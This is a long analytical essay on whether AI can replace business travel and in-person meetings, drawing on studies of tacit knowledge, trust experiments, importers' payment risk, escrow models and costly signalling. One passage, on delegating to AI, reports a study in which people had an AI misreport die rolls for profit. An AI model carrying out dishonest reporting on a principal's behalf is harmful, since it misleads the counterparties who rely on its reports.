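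The best argument against relying on this record is that a technology can complement existing work for a long time before another replaces it. Railways created work for horses throughout the nineteenth century because horses hauled goods to and from the stations. Trucks then took over that hauling. A forecaster in 1900 could have seen that faster transport had brought horses more work for seventy years, but this would not have helped predict the effect of the truck. Similarly, computers that handled information left persuasion and reassurance to people, but AI can attempt both.

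But people, unlike horses, have a say in whether they are replaced, because they decide whether to send software in their place. A hospital director who has let software choose a supplier can still insist on dinner with the supplier's boss before signing a ten-year contract. So earlier technologies may be a fair guide as long as people make the large decisions on both sides, even if AI becomes very good at conversation. Trade in low-technology goods hardly responded to faster flights between Europe and Asia, so software could take over those deals without removing many trips. Trips mattered most for advanced products, which Söderlund thinks require more physical presence, so meetings may last longest there. To replace those visits, AI would have to learn what people get from them or find a way to do without it.

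## Whether machines can acquire the know-how that people pass on in person

People can pick up know-how on a visit that nobody has written down. Polanyi used cycling to explain why some of it stays unwritten. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he worked out that to stay upright, a cyclist must steer toward the side the bicycle is falling to, along a curve whose tightness depends on the lean and the speed. At the same lean, halving the speed requires a curve four times as tight. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and a child who memorized it would still fall off. Children learn by wobbling along while a parent holds the saddle.

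A machine with a good sensor and a fast processor could ride by the rule, though, so people's inability to put a skill into words doesn't settle whether a machine can have it. Much depends on why the skill hasn't been written down, and the best-known study of that question is about a laser.

### Building a laser from the instructions

In early 1970, a Canadian defense laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at ordinary air pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. The sociologist Harry Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Much had been written about the laser by then, but nobody he interviewed had built one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded learned from people who already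 had one, through visits backed up by phone calls or by moving a scientist from one laboratory to another.

Even visitors often failed once they got home, because their hosts didn't fully understand their own lasers. One developer had four mutually contradictory theories of how the device worked. Another laboratory's laser worked because of an electrical property of its transformer that everyone thought insignificant, and a Canadian scientist noticed this only because of his previous experience. The metal electrodes caused the most trouble. One laboratory received equations for their shape and the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and it found the job impossible. But another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one did so with lengths of aluminum banister rail.

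Some of this know-how was easy to put into words, but people kept it to themselves. The British universities were competing, so their scientists would answer a visitor's questions without volunteering anything. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to prove you have done something, but never enough for anyone else to do it. One later article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it still phoned the authors first, and changed the electrode material as a result.

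Collins allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without reading anything. Seven laboratories and one device are also limited evidence for a general theory. But the case shows how much "tacit" can cover, and in a 2010 book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what keeps it tacit. Relational knowledge is what people could explain but don't, because they are secretive or don't realize what the listener is missing. Somatic knowledge, such as cycling, depends on how human bodies and brains work. Collective knowledge comes from living in a society, as when a cyclist in traffic senses which drivers will give way. According to a review by Taber (2013), Collins thinks collective knowledge is located in society rather than in any one person, and that it explains why people can do things machines can't.

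If he is right, relational knowledge should be the easiest for AI to acquire, since somebody only has to say it.

### What colleagues teach each other

Much of the know-how that passes between colleagues is easy to put into words, but they don't ask for it. *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment at an American call center that sells television, phone and internet packages. The phone system assigned calls at random, yet agents at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than those at the 25th. The researchers paired up 653 agents for four weeks. They encouraged some pairs to meet, discuss their sales problems and write down each other's advice on a worksheet, with a free lunch later in the week. They offered other pairs a bonus for raising their joint sales.

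Revenue per call rose 24% among the pairs that met and 13% among those with only the bonus, compared with control groups. Twenty weeks later, the agents who had met were still selling 18 to 21% more than the control groups, while the bonus-only pairs no longer outsold them. Agents gained most when their partner was a strong seller, so they had probably learned something rather than just tried harder.

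The sales agents had shared an office all along and knew who the best sellers were. One agent said that an "intimidation factor" had stopped her from asking for advice and that the meetings gave her an excuse to ask. Sandvik told Tulane's Freeman School, in *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* (2020), that shared space isn't always enough and that managers have to intervene. Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets recorded specific but ordinary advice, such as how to pitch a bundle or what to do when a customer fails a credit check. The researchers didn't test whether the pairs would have done as well by phone, and nothing on the worksheets suggests that they couldn't have.

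The best evidence that sitting together matters in itself comes from software engineers at a Fortune 500 online retailer, whose colleagues review their code in writing before it goes live. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, compared teams in one building with teams split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. Before the pandemic, engineers on the single-building teams received 1.92 (23.9%) more comments on each program. When the offices closed and everyone worked remotely, that advantage shrank by 1.47 comments. The researchers attribute those 1.47 comments, an 18.3% increase in feedback, to sitting near teammates.

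Having teammates in a building a short walk away reduced feedback among engineers as much as having them several states away. When a team that sat together hired one distant member, feedback among the others also dropped sharply, probably because the team moved its meetings online. Most of these engineers were new to the firm, and the youngest and newest gained most from sitting with their team. When the firm later called staff back for three days a week, engineers on teams that shared an office became 1.4 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than those on scattered teams. This is a large effect, since such bugs occurred in 3.5% of programs.

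Training beginners in person took up senior engineers' time, so they wrote less code when they sat near their colleagues. Emanuel and colleagues also found that the firm hired older workers while its offices were closed and returned to hiring younger ones afterwards. They estimate that remote work accounts for 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates between 2017–2019 and 2022–2024. An AI reviewer that commented on every draft would save the senior engineers this time and might make it worthwhile to train beginners remotely, but it might also write the beginners' code.

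Sitting together made engineers in this study more willing to ask for feedback, but the comments they received were all digital text. The firm had kept every comment, so the researchers could count 174,014 of them.

### Whether new ideas need a shared room

Researchers have argued for years about whether people need to be in the same place to come up with a new technique, as opposed to teaching a known one. Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav published an experiment on generating ideas in *Nature* in 2022. According to Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at a telecommunications company's sites in five countries and paired them at random, either face to face or by video, to think up new products and choose one to submit. The pairs in the same room produced more ideas, and more creative ones. The pairs on video were just as good at choosing between ideas, and Scientific American reports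 that the quality of the final idea didn't differ. According to Medical Xpress (2022), the researchers excluded the results from a group of engineers in Poland who met in a hotel conference room and were distracted by the coffee and cookies.

Know-how may have had little to do with the difference. Brucks suggests turning the camera off so that people can walk and look around, because she thinks people are most creative when they are "unfocused and free". If a phone call would work nearly as well as a meeting, the problem is staring at a screen, and better software or a pair of headphones could fix it.

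For ideas that take years to develop, researchers have to rely on citations. Lin, Frey and Wu (2022), in *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, and Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, both score how far a paper displaces the work it builds on:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both the new paper and at least one of its sources, and c is the number that cite its sources but not the new paper. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its sources, D is 0.4. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

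Carl Benedikt Frey is an author of both studies, which reach different conclusions about recent years.

| | Lin and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as working together | Everyone in the same city | Everyone at the same institution |
| What counts as disruptive | A score above zero | A score in the top tenth |
| Papers by teams working together | 20.4% disruptive, after controls | About 10% disruptive |
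| Penalty for working apart | 0.9 points | 0.6 points when the same team splits up |
| Recent years | Penalty in every period | No clear effect after 2010, a benefit after 2015 |

Chen and colleagues credit the reversal to tools such as Zoom, Slack and shared documents, most of which appeared after 2010. As a check, they show that working apart harmed teams less in countries with better broadband, though the estimate is only borderline significant. The studies may disagree partly because they define working together differently. Two professors at different universities in Boston, who can still meet in person, count as working together in one study and as working apart in the other. Papers published after 2015 have also had little time to collect citations, so their scores are the least reliable.

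Whichever study is right about recent years, distance now seems to have little effect on the number of breakthroughs, but it has a larger effect on who takes part in them. Lin and colleagues read the author contribution statements of 89,575 papers. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of their projects when the team shared a city and 51% when it didn't. Remote teams also seldom involved junior scientists at this stage. In these teams, two authors with equal numbers of citations conceived the research together in 33% of cases, compared with 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In teams that shared a city, the difference in citations hardly mattered.

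Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, found that scientific teams spread further apart after 2020 and that their preprints received fewer citations in the first year. They attribute this to the loss of chance meetings in person. But they compare periods rather than teams that met with teams that didn't, and much else changed in those years. The evidence is therefore weak, especially since Lin and colleagues found that papers by more distant teams receive more citations.

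### Trips that start something

Scientists also travel to find people to work with. In *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?*, Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé (2020) used the expansion of Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, to measure how cheaper travel affects collaboration. They tracked more than 20,000 scientists in American chemistry departments from the early 1990s to 2013. After Southwest began flying between two universities' airports, collaborations between their chemists rose by 30% to 110%. The new projects were more novel and of higher quality, and good scientists at weaker departments benefited most.

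The trips must have given these chemists something email couldn't, but it may not have been know-how. Some of the additional projects relied on specialized equipment, and a chemist who flies to Ohio to use someone else's instrument needs it more than a face-to-face conversation.

In *Knowledge Diffusion in the Network of International Business Travel* (2020), Coscia, Neffke and Hausmann used corporate payment cards to map business trips between countries. They found that an industry grows in places that receive visitors from countries specializing in it. Travel predicted this growth better than trade, foreign investment or migration did. Coscia writes in *The Effect of Shutting Down International Travels* that doubling the number of visitors would raise industrial activity by around 6 to 14%. Comparisons between countries with different visa rules suggest that the visits cause the growth.

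The card data covered 2011 to 2016 but didn't include the travelers' industries. The researchers assumed, for example, that if a fifth of Japanese firms made cars, a fifth of Japanese travelers worked for carmakers. Coscia argues that errors from this assumption would make the effect look smaller than it is. The same estimates imply that world output would fall by 4.82% if Germany stopped sending business travelers forever. That is about the size of the German economy, so the estimates probably shouldn't be applied to such an extreme case. The data also can't distinguish a visitor who teaches from one who sells or repairs a machine.

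### Copying people who can't explain what they do

In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied software that suggested replies to customer-support agents as they typed to customers. The software didn't depend on agents talking to each other, as sharing know-how at Sandvik's call center did. Its developers had trained it on past chats, along with data on which problems the agents solved, how long each chat took and which agents were the top performers. Of the 5,172 agents studied, roughly 1,600 got the tool and the rest served as a comparison. The tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average. Beginners gained far more, while the best agents gained little and the quality of their work slipped slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience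 and no tool. When the system went down, agents who had used it for a while still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they had learned from it.

The top agents didn't have to explain what they did, and might not have been able to. The model could learn their habits because the firm had kept every sentence they typed and knew which chats had gone well. This suggests AI can acquire tacit knowledge when the skilled person's work leaves a record and someone can tell good results from bad.

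The engineers' comments meet both conditions, since the retailer recorded both the comments and which code it had to withdraw. The sales advice meets them too, now that software can transcribe calls. A conversation in which two scientists conceive a project usually leaves no record, and it may take ten years to learn whether the idea was any good. The electrical properties of the transformer in the laser laboratory failed the first condition because nobody thought them worth writing down.

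The chat assistant is also evidence against the idea that machines can't acquire collective knowledge. Calming an angry customer requires interpreting a social situation, and the model learned to help with that from text. Language models learn from an enormous amount of writing by members of a society, which may be enough participation in that society for many purposes. Learning from text works less well for the unwritten rules of one office, such as which deadlines are real, because little is written about them and they change when the boss does. Deming's point that people learn from far fewer examples still applies to these rules.

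### Know-how in the hands

Laboratory work is harder to pass on in text, as the laser builders found. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. Newer models may do better than the mid-2025 ones tested. But an adviser who relies on a novice's description of the problem learns only what the novice has noticed, and a novice is as unlikely to mention the detail that matters as the laser builders were to mention the transformer.

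Engineers commonly teach robots by steering them through a task by remote control and recording every movement. This captures a person's skill as data without anyone having to describe it. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that, in a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models control of a simulated humanoid for ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

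These results are impressive, but a 96% success rate still means frequent failure in work with many steps. If each of ten steps goes right 96% of the time, the whole job goes right 66% of the time. At 99% a step, it goes right 90% of the time. A factory can have a person check for errors at the end of the line, but a plumber's mistake may go unnoticed until the ceiling leaks. Robots are also most advanced in places like the production line, where the same parts arrive in the same way all day and a company can collect thousands of examples.

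### What recording changes

Firms can now record and transcribe meetings at almost no cost, and a worker wearing a camera can record a whole repair or experiment. Much know-how has stayed tacit because writing it down was tedious, and recording avoids that work. Recordings could also reveal things the experts don't know. A person who visited two laser laboratories had little chance of noticing that the transformer mattered, but a model with video and instrument readings from two hundred attempts, half of them failures, might discover this quickly.

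A camera records movement but not touch, so capturing the baker's feel for dough would need sensors in a glove. People also behave differently when they know someone may watch the recording. The call-center agents already found it hard to admit ignorance to a colleague, and they would probably ask fewer questions if their manager could search the transcript. But a beginner can ask a chatbot the same question repeatedly without having to feel embarrassed. If fear of looking foolish is the main thing that stops people from learning, as Sandvik and colleagues suspect, AI may spread ordinary know-how better than an open-plan office does.

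A record of what experts do also leaves out the options they considered and rejected, unless they think aloud as they work. Apprentices learn about some of these options by asking why. An AI system that could interrupt a surgeon or a machinist with good questions would learn more than one that only watched, though the expert might not tolerate the interruptions for long.

### Getting there another way

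AI may not need the know-how. The American laboratory that used banister rail never learned to machine the electrodes that its British counterpart had failed to make, because its method didn't require that skill. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It did this without the judgment that Go masters had been passing on to pupils for centuries.

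Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games in a few days, but most trades aren't like that. Suppose a laser has six details that might matter, each with three plausible settings, and each attempt takes two weeks to build. Trying all 729 combinations would take 28 years. A visit to a working laser that settled four of the six details would leave nine combinations, or about four months' work. If a computer could simulate each attempt in a minute, it could try all 729 in about twelve hours, and the visit would save almost no time. But a simulation is only as good as the theory behind it, and in 1971 one of the laser's developers had four different theories of how it worked.

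Know-how that people pass on in person is most valuable where experiments are slow and theory is poor. AI should reduce its value more in chemistry or engineering, wherever simulations become reliable, than in fields such as childcare, where nobody can run the necessary experiments. In business, a change of method may make a whole category of skill unnecessary. For example, a salesperson's sense of when a buyer is about to give in is useless once a program does the buying.

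When AI needs to learn from people, those people have to agree to it. A firm can require its own staff to wear cameras, but its best workers may resist, since the chat assistant helped beginners catch up with the top agents and helped the top agents very little. At Sandvik's call center, part of each agent's pay depended on how they did compared with colleagues. A firm can't require another firm's staff to be recorded. The laser laboratories described themselves as open to anyone, yet some showed visitors only parts of the apparatus. A supplier who lets a customer's engineer walk the factory floor may refuse if the engineer's glasses are recording everything for a model that the supplier's competitors also use. Engineers may therefore keep making such visits long after AI has learned everything either firm is willing to record.

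## Whether trust requires a person in the room

A customer's engineer who visits a supplier's factory learns about the process and forms an opinion of the people who run it. AI might learn the process some other way, but the customer would still have to decide whether to pay a large deposit to people it had never met.

How much you have to trust a seller depends on what the seller could get away with. A shopper who inspects a coat and buys it on the spot needs little trust, while one who pays three months before delivery needs a lot. Meeting the seller can make the risk easier to accept. You notice more in person, such as a pause before the seller answers a question about delivery dates. You also gain some shared history, even if it is only one lunch, a reason to think you will have to face each other again, and someone to hold responsible if something goes wrong.

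Nardi and Whittaker, in *The Place of Face-to-Face Communication in Distributed Work*, interviewed 22 people, such as publicists and designers, whose work depended on outsiders. The interviewees said that touch, shared meals and shared events created the bonds that their later calls and emails relied on. One publicist steered a well-known journalist through a crowd to meet the chief executive, and expected this to get the next email answered. The bonds also faded, so people had to keep renewing them. These accounts show what people believe meetings do, and experiments can test whether they are right.

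### Cooperation among strangers

Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002), in *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, had 66 groups of three strangers, mostly students, play an investment game for money. Each round, every player received 30 tokens to keep or put in a shared pot. Kept tokens doubled in value. Tokens in the pot tripled, but the three players split the pot evenly, whatever each had put in. If everyone contributed everything, each player ended the round with 90 tokens. If one player kept everything while the other two contributed everything, that player got 120 and the others got 60, the same as if nobody had shared. Every five rounds, the highest earner won a bonus and the group discussed the game, either face to face or by video, phone or text chat.

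Groups that could only type earned significantly less than the rest. Groups on video or the phone earned about as much over the whole game as those that met, but took longer to reach full cooperation, a pattern the researchers call delayed trust. The researchers also found what they call fragile trust, in which one player would break the agreement between discussions, the others would retaliate, and cooperation would fall further than it did in groups that met.

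A slow start in building trust matters little to firms that will deal with each other for ten years. Fragile trust matters more, because the players cheated when they could gain by it. Cheap conference phones did as well as a video system built to allow eye contact, so the experiment detected no difference from seeing a face. Most of the improvement over typing seems to come from hearing a voice.

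One meeting may be enough to make trust more durable. Rocco (1996), in *Cooperative Efforts in Electronic Contexts*, ran a similar game with groups of six. Three groups talked face to face and cooperated to the end. Six groups used only email and reached agreements, but one or two members soon broke them and cooperation collapsed. Another three groups also used email but had met the day before for a team-building exercise, and they cooperated almost as well as the face-to-face groups. The sample was small, with only twelve groups. The meeting may not have to be in person. In another experiment that Bos worked on, strangers who first got acquainted by text chat trusted each other nearly as much as people who had met.

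The gap is much larger for requests between strangers. Roghanizad and Bohns (2016), in *Ask in Person*, had 45 students each ask ten strangers at their university to fill in a questionnaire. Those who asked in person got 7.15 acceptances on average and those who emailed got 0.21, though both groups had expected about five.

People ignore emails for many reasons besides distrust, so in a second study, researchers asked for an unpaid favor from people who had already agreed to a paid task. In person, 78% said yes, compared with about 35% by email, though the email figure comes from only 44 people. People asked in person also reported trusting the person asking more, but they found it more uncomfortable to refuse, so some of those who agreed may have felt pressured. In a 2022 follow-up summarized by Toronto Metropolitan University, asking in person worked better than any other channel, and richer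 channels worked better than email.

### Paying before the goods arrive

Importers who pay in advance have more to lose than students in a laboratory. Startz (2021), in *The value of face-to-face*, surveyed 620 importers in Lagos, Nigeria, who bought goods such as clothes and electronics, most often from China. They made over 97% of their payments before receiving the goods, so a supplier could take the money and send nothing. Most had smartphones and dealt with suppliers by phone and text message, yet 61% had traveled abroad for business at least once in two years. A trip to China cost $2,238 on average, more than the shipping and port costs of the goods bought on it.

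Startz found that importers didn't travel less as their relationships with suppliers aged, though they should have if the trips were for getting to know suppliers. Importers who travel can find the latest styles, see the goods and pay on the spot. On this account, a trip makes trust unnecessary more than it builds it, so the importer needs another trip for the next order.

Importers who order from home protect themselves by overpaying. A simplified version of Startz's model shows why. Suppose an order costs the supplier c to make, the importer pays a price P in advance, and δ is the chance that the importer will order from the same supplier next time. An honest supplier earns P − c on this order and on each repeat, which adds up to (P − c)/(1 − δ). A dishonest one keeps P and never hears from the importer again. Honesty pays only if

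P ≥ c/δ

If δ is 0.87, goods that cost $100 to make have to sell for about $115. Startz estimates that importers who order remotely pay an average premium of 15.5%. The estimate depends on the model, but importers who sometimes traveled to a country and sometimes ordered from it remotely showed a similar difference of about 14%.

An escrow service holds the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, and so does part of the work of a visit. If the service catches a fraction q of cheating suppliers and returns the money, the condition becomes

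P ≥ c / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − δ))

| Chance of ordering from the same supplier again (δ) | Premium without escrow | Premium if escrow catches half of cheats | Premium if escrow catches all cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.87 | 15% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 100% | 33% | 0% |

The online marketplace Alibaba charged 5% for such a service. An importer in the middle row would save money with it even if it caught only half of cheats. One in the top row, who nearly always goes back to the same supplier, would lose money. Startz calculates that 88% of importers buying from China would use the service if it always caught cheats. But only 31% had ever used Alibaba at all, from which Startz infers that they thought the service had less than a 50% chance of getting a dispute right. An escrow company can be careless or biased, so importers have to trust it instead of the supplier.

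Reliable courts can also substitute for visits. *Proximity as a Substitute of Contract Enforcement in Specialized Trade* (Espinoza and Morales-Arilla, 2026) studies trade in parts that a supplier has to customize for one buyer. Countries with reliable courts export more of these parts, but the advantage disappears among the closest tenth of country pairs, where buyers can easily visit. Business travel fits the same pattern. The paper's estimates imply that doubling the distance to a country cuts spending on business travel there by about 62% if its courts are the weakest, compared with 40% if they are the strongest.

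The trade pattern was just as strong in 2021 and 2023, after firms had learned to work by video. Espinoza and Morales-Arilla take this as evidence that digital tools haven't removed the need to meet. But neighboring countries differ from distant ones in many other ways, and the study has no data on meetings.

A contract doesn't end the need for visits even where the courts are good. Venture capital investors buy stakes in young companies and usually get a say in how they are run. In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend studied new airline routes that shortened the trip between American investors and companies they already partly owned, saving an average of about two hours per round trip. Afterwards, the companies produced 3.1% more patents, with 5.8% more citations per patent, and were somewhat more likely to go public or sell for a good price. The gains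 came mainly from better access for the lead investor, who does most of the supervision.

These investors had already chosen the companies, so the trips weren't helping them pick better ones. In a survey, almost 90% of 306 investors agreed that a direct flight would lead them to visit more often. But investors also visit to give advice, and the results can't separate the effect of advice from that of checking up on the founders. The data end in 2006, before most firms could hold a decent video call.

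### Whether people trust machines

The other party was a person in all these studies. An AI system can imitate the cues people rely on, such as a warm voice, but it can't feel embarrassed when it meets them again.

The largest experiment on how people respond to an AI in a human role, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2026), randomly assigned applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. According to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, the agent disclosed at the start of the call that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), found that they were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there after a month. Applicants rated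 the AI interviews about as highly as the human ones.

A third group of applicants could choose their interviewer, and 78% chose the AI, probably partly because they could get an interview with it sooner. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose it, perhaps because they expected a machine to judge them less harshly. But eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that applicants found the AI much less natural to talk to, and that technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews.

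The experiment shows that people will talk openly to a machine, since the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring than the recruiters did. It is weaker evidence of trust, because the applicants risked little. Their alternative was a short call with a stranger, and a person still read the results. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka and Palikot, 2025) reports that 75% of candidates invited to an AI interview never completed it. Whether they finished seemed to depend more on how much they wanted a job than on how well they would have done, so the low completion rate may not reflect distrust.

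Distrust is clearer when people want sympathy. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, found that people who had described a personal situation felt more heard after a reply from an AI than after one from a person, but less heard once they learned that an AI had written it. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people. Every reply came from an AI, but participants who were told that a person had written it rated it as more empathic and supportive. The difference was largest for replies that expressed shared feeling or care, and smaller for those that only showed understanding.

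That pattern makes sense if people read a caring message as evidence about the sender. "I'm so sorry, I've been thinking about you" means less from a program that hasn't been thinking about you, but a good summary of your problem is useful whoever wrote it.

An AI label may matter less after weeks of use. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the rest waited. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, a much larger drop than in the waiting group. Participants knew that Therabot was a program, yet they rated their bond with it about as highly as patients typically rate their bond with a human therapist. They may have needed time to build trust, like the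 groups that played Bos's game by phone.

The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, and its participants had volunteered to try a chatbot. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a user seemed to be in danger or the program gave a bad answer. Participants may have felt safe partly because a university clinic was supervising.

Telling customers that they are talking to a machine can reduce sales. In a 2019 field experiment on more than 6,200 customers of a financial firm, Luo and colleagues found that a chatbot making sales calls did as well as experienced staff when it didn't identify itself. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. The technology and the public have both changed since then, and the AI interviewer did well despite identifying itself. But a customer can hang up on a sales call more easily than an applicant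 can abandon an interview, and has more reason to suspect the caller's motives.

Recent work on hiring suggests that people mind AI decisions less if a person is accountable for them. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, describes two studies by Zhou and colleagues published this year. Rejected applicants thought better of the company if a human manager had reviewed the AI's decision. They valued the manager's involvement without needing to meet in person.

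### A person relying on an AI

People can't meet a machine in person, so the firm behind it has to supply the grounds for trust that a meeting would have provided. A track record takes the place of shared history. A patient who has known a doctor for ten years has perhaps thirty visits to judge from, while an AI adviser may have handled millions of cases. If someone publishes the results honestly, they are much better evidence than a good bedside manner.

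When a chatbot serves customers, the firm's wish to keep them takes the place of the prospect of meeting again, and legal liability takes the place of personal responsibility. Jake Moffatt bought full-price tickets from Air Canada after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount later. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him C$812, including interest and fees. A customer who can hold the airline liable for its chatbot's errors has less need to trust the chatbot.

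Firms can go further and offer a guarantee. Suppose an AI tax adviser makes a mistake that costs the client $50,000 in one case in 10,000. The expected loss is $5 a case, so the provider can promise to cover such losses and add a little to its fee. If the mistake rate were one in 100, the expected loss would be $500 a case, and few providers could afford the promise.

Insurance works less well against mistakes that affect many people at once. A careless accountant harms only their own clients, but a faulty software update could give the same wrong advice to 10,000 people in an afternoon. At $50,000 each, the losses would total $500 million. An insurer could refuse to cover that, or charge so much that a human accountant would be cheaper. Money is also a poor remedy for a medical error or a child's unhappy year with a bad tutor, so some people will want a human to check the AI's work there,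 however good its record is.

### People whose AI agents deal for them

Suppose instead that a shoe importer in Lagos and a factory owner in Guangzhou each use an AI agent to negotiate orders. The factory owner might cheat the importer, and the importer's own agent might agree to something foolish. American law settles part of this. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, electronic agents can bind their owners to a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

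Written spending limits for each agent and a full log of the negotiation can replace much of what the two owners would have done in meetings. The log is better evidence than either side's memory of what was said in a meeting. The owners might still want to meet, though. Rocco's email groups kept cooperating after a single meeting, so agents may be able to work from trust that their owners have already built. Meeting also lets the owners safely exchange the codes their agents will use to recognize each other, now that software can fake a face on a video call.

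But nobody in Rocco's game handed their decisions to software, and doing so may make cheating easier. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Others had an AI report the rolls and told it only how far to favor profit over accuracy, so they could profit from a lie without telling it themselves. Fewer than a fifth of them were honest.

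If business owners behave the same way, agents will make trust between firms more fragile even when the owners like each other. The obvious remedy is to hold owners responsible for what their agents do, as if the owners had acted themselves. This helps only if the other side can prove what the agent did, which is another reason to require the log.

Startz's importers also kept traveling after years with the same supplier, because each order put their money at risk again. A shipment bought on a trip to China was worth $26,912 on average, about as much as the median importer sold in a year. With that much at stake, having met the supplier before may not be enough. Escrow is more attractive if AI makes disputes cheaper to settle. Startz calculates that at a fee of 1%, more than half of importers would use escrow even if it resolved fewer than one in five disputes correctly.

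### Agents dealing with no human judgment

Meeting in person can't reassure anyone when no person judges either side of a deal. For years, trading programs have bought and sold shares without knowing who is on the other side, because a clearing house stands between them, collects deposits from both and covers the loss if one fails to pay. This works because one share in a company is the same as another and a record is enough to show that the seller has delivered it.

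Elsewhere, AI agents could make trust problems worse before they make them better. People tend to go back to a familiar supplier, while an agent can search the whole market for every order. If that cuts the chance of a repeat order from 0.87 to 0.50, the premium needed to keep a supplier honest rises from 15% to 100%. Shared ratings would help, because a supplier who cheated one agent would lose all the other agents' business. They would help less if suppliers could use AI to write the ratings.

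A deposit works without any prospect of repeat business. Suppose an escrow service holds the payment P, and the supplier also puts down a deposit D and loses both if someone catches it cheating, which happens with probability q. Honesty then pays if

D ≥ c/q − P

For a part that costs $90 to make and sells for $100, the supplier doesn't have to put down a deposit if checks catch nine cheats in ten. It has to put down $80 if they catch half, and $800 if they catch one in ten. An agent can calculate the deposit instantly, but the amount depends on how well someone can check the goods.

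Software can check a data file in seconds, and a camera or a hired inspector can check most shoes. But a part customized for one machine may look perfect and fail after a month. Espinoza and Morales-Arilla found that buyers in this kind of trade depend on good courts or on being close enough to visit. The buyer needs the visit for inspection, so a robot might eventually do it if the supplier lets it in. A supplier who refuses because of what the robot might record could offer a larger deposit instead.

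## Whether cheap machine-made communication makes showing up a stronger signal

A supplier's deposit protects the buyer and is also a costly signal. A long flight to meet a customer can be one too. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work, using education as his example. Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are able, and able people find it easier to get a degree. If the degree is hard enough, only able people will choose to get one, and employers can treat it as a sign of ability even if the courses teach nothing useful.

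Under Spence's condition, a signal separates two types of people only if sending it is worthwhile for one type and not for the other. Suppose a company wants a partner for a joint venture. A serious partner expects to gain 10 from a deal. A time-waster, who mostly wants a look at the company's plans, expects to gain 4. If a trip to meet the company costs 6, the serious partner would net 4 by traveling and the time-waster would lose 2. Only the serious partner travels, so the company can tell who is serious by who turns up.

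| Signal | Cost | Serious partner's net gain | Time-waster's net gain | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter that takes real effort | 5 | 5 | −1 | Serious partner only |
| Letter that AI writes | 0.1 | 9.9 | 3.9 | Both |
| Trip | 6 | 4 | −2 | Serious partner only |
| Trip by a hired stand-in | 3 | 7 | 1 | Both |

A careful letter used to pass Spence's test too. Now that AI can write one for almost nothing, it separates nobody.

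A trip takes as much effort as it always did, so it is no better a test of seriousness than before, but it has become more useful because letters no longer show who is serious. Suppose half of all would-be partners are serious. When letters took effort, only serious partners wrote, and a company learned nothing more by insisting on a visit. Now everyone writes, and a visit raises the company's confidence that a partner is serious from 50% to 100%. Making writing almost effortless has left serious partners worse off, because a letter used to take 5 units of effort, while a letter and a trip now take 6.1.

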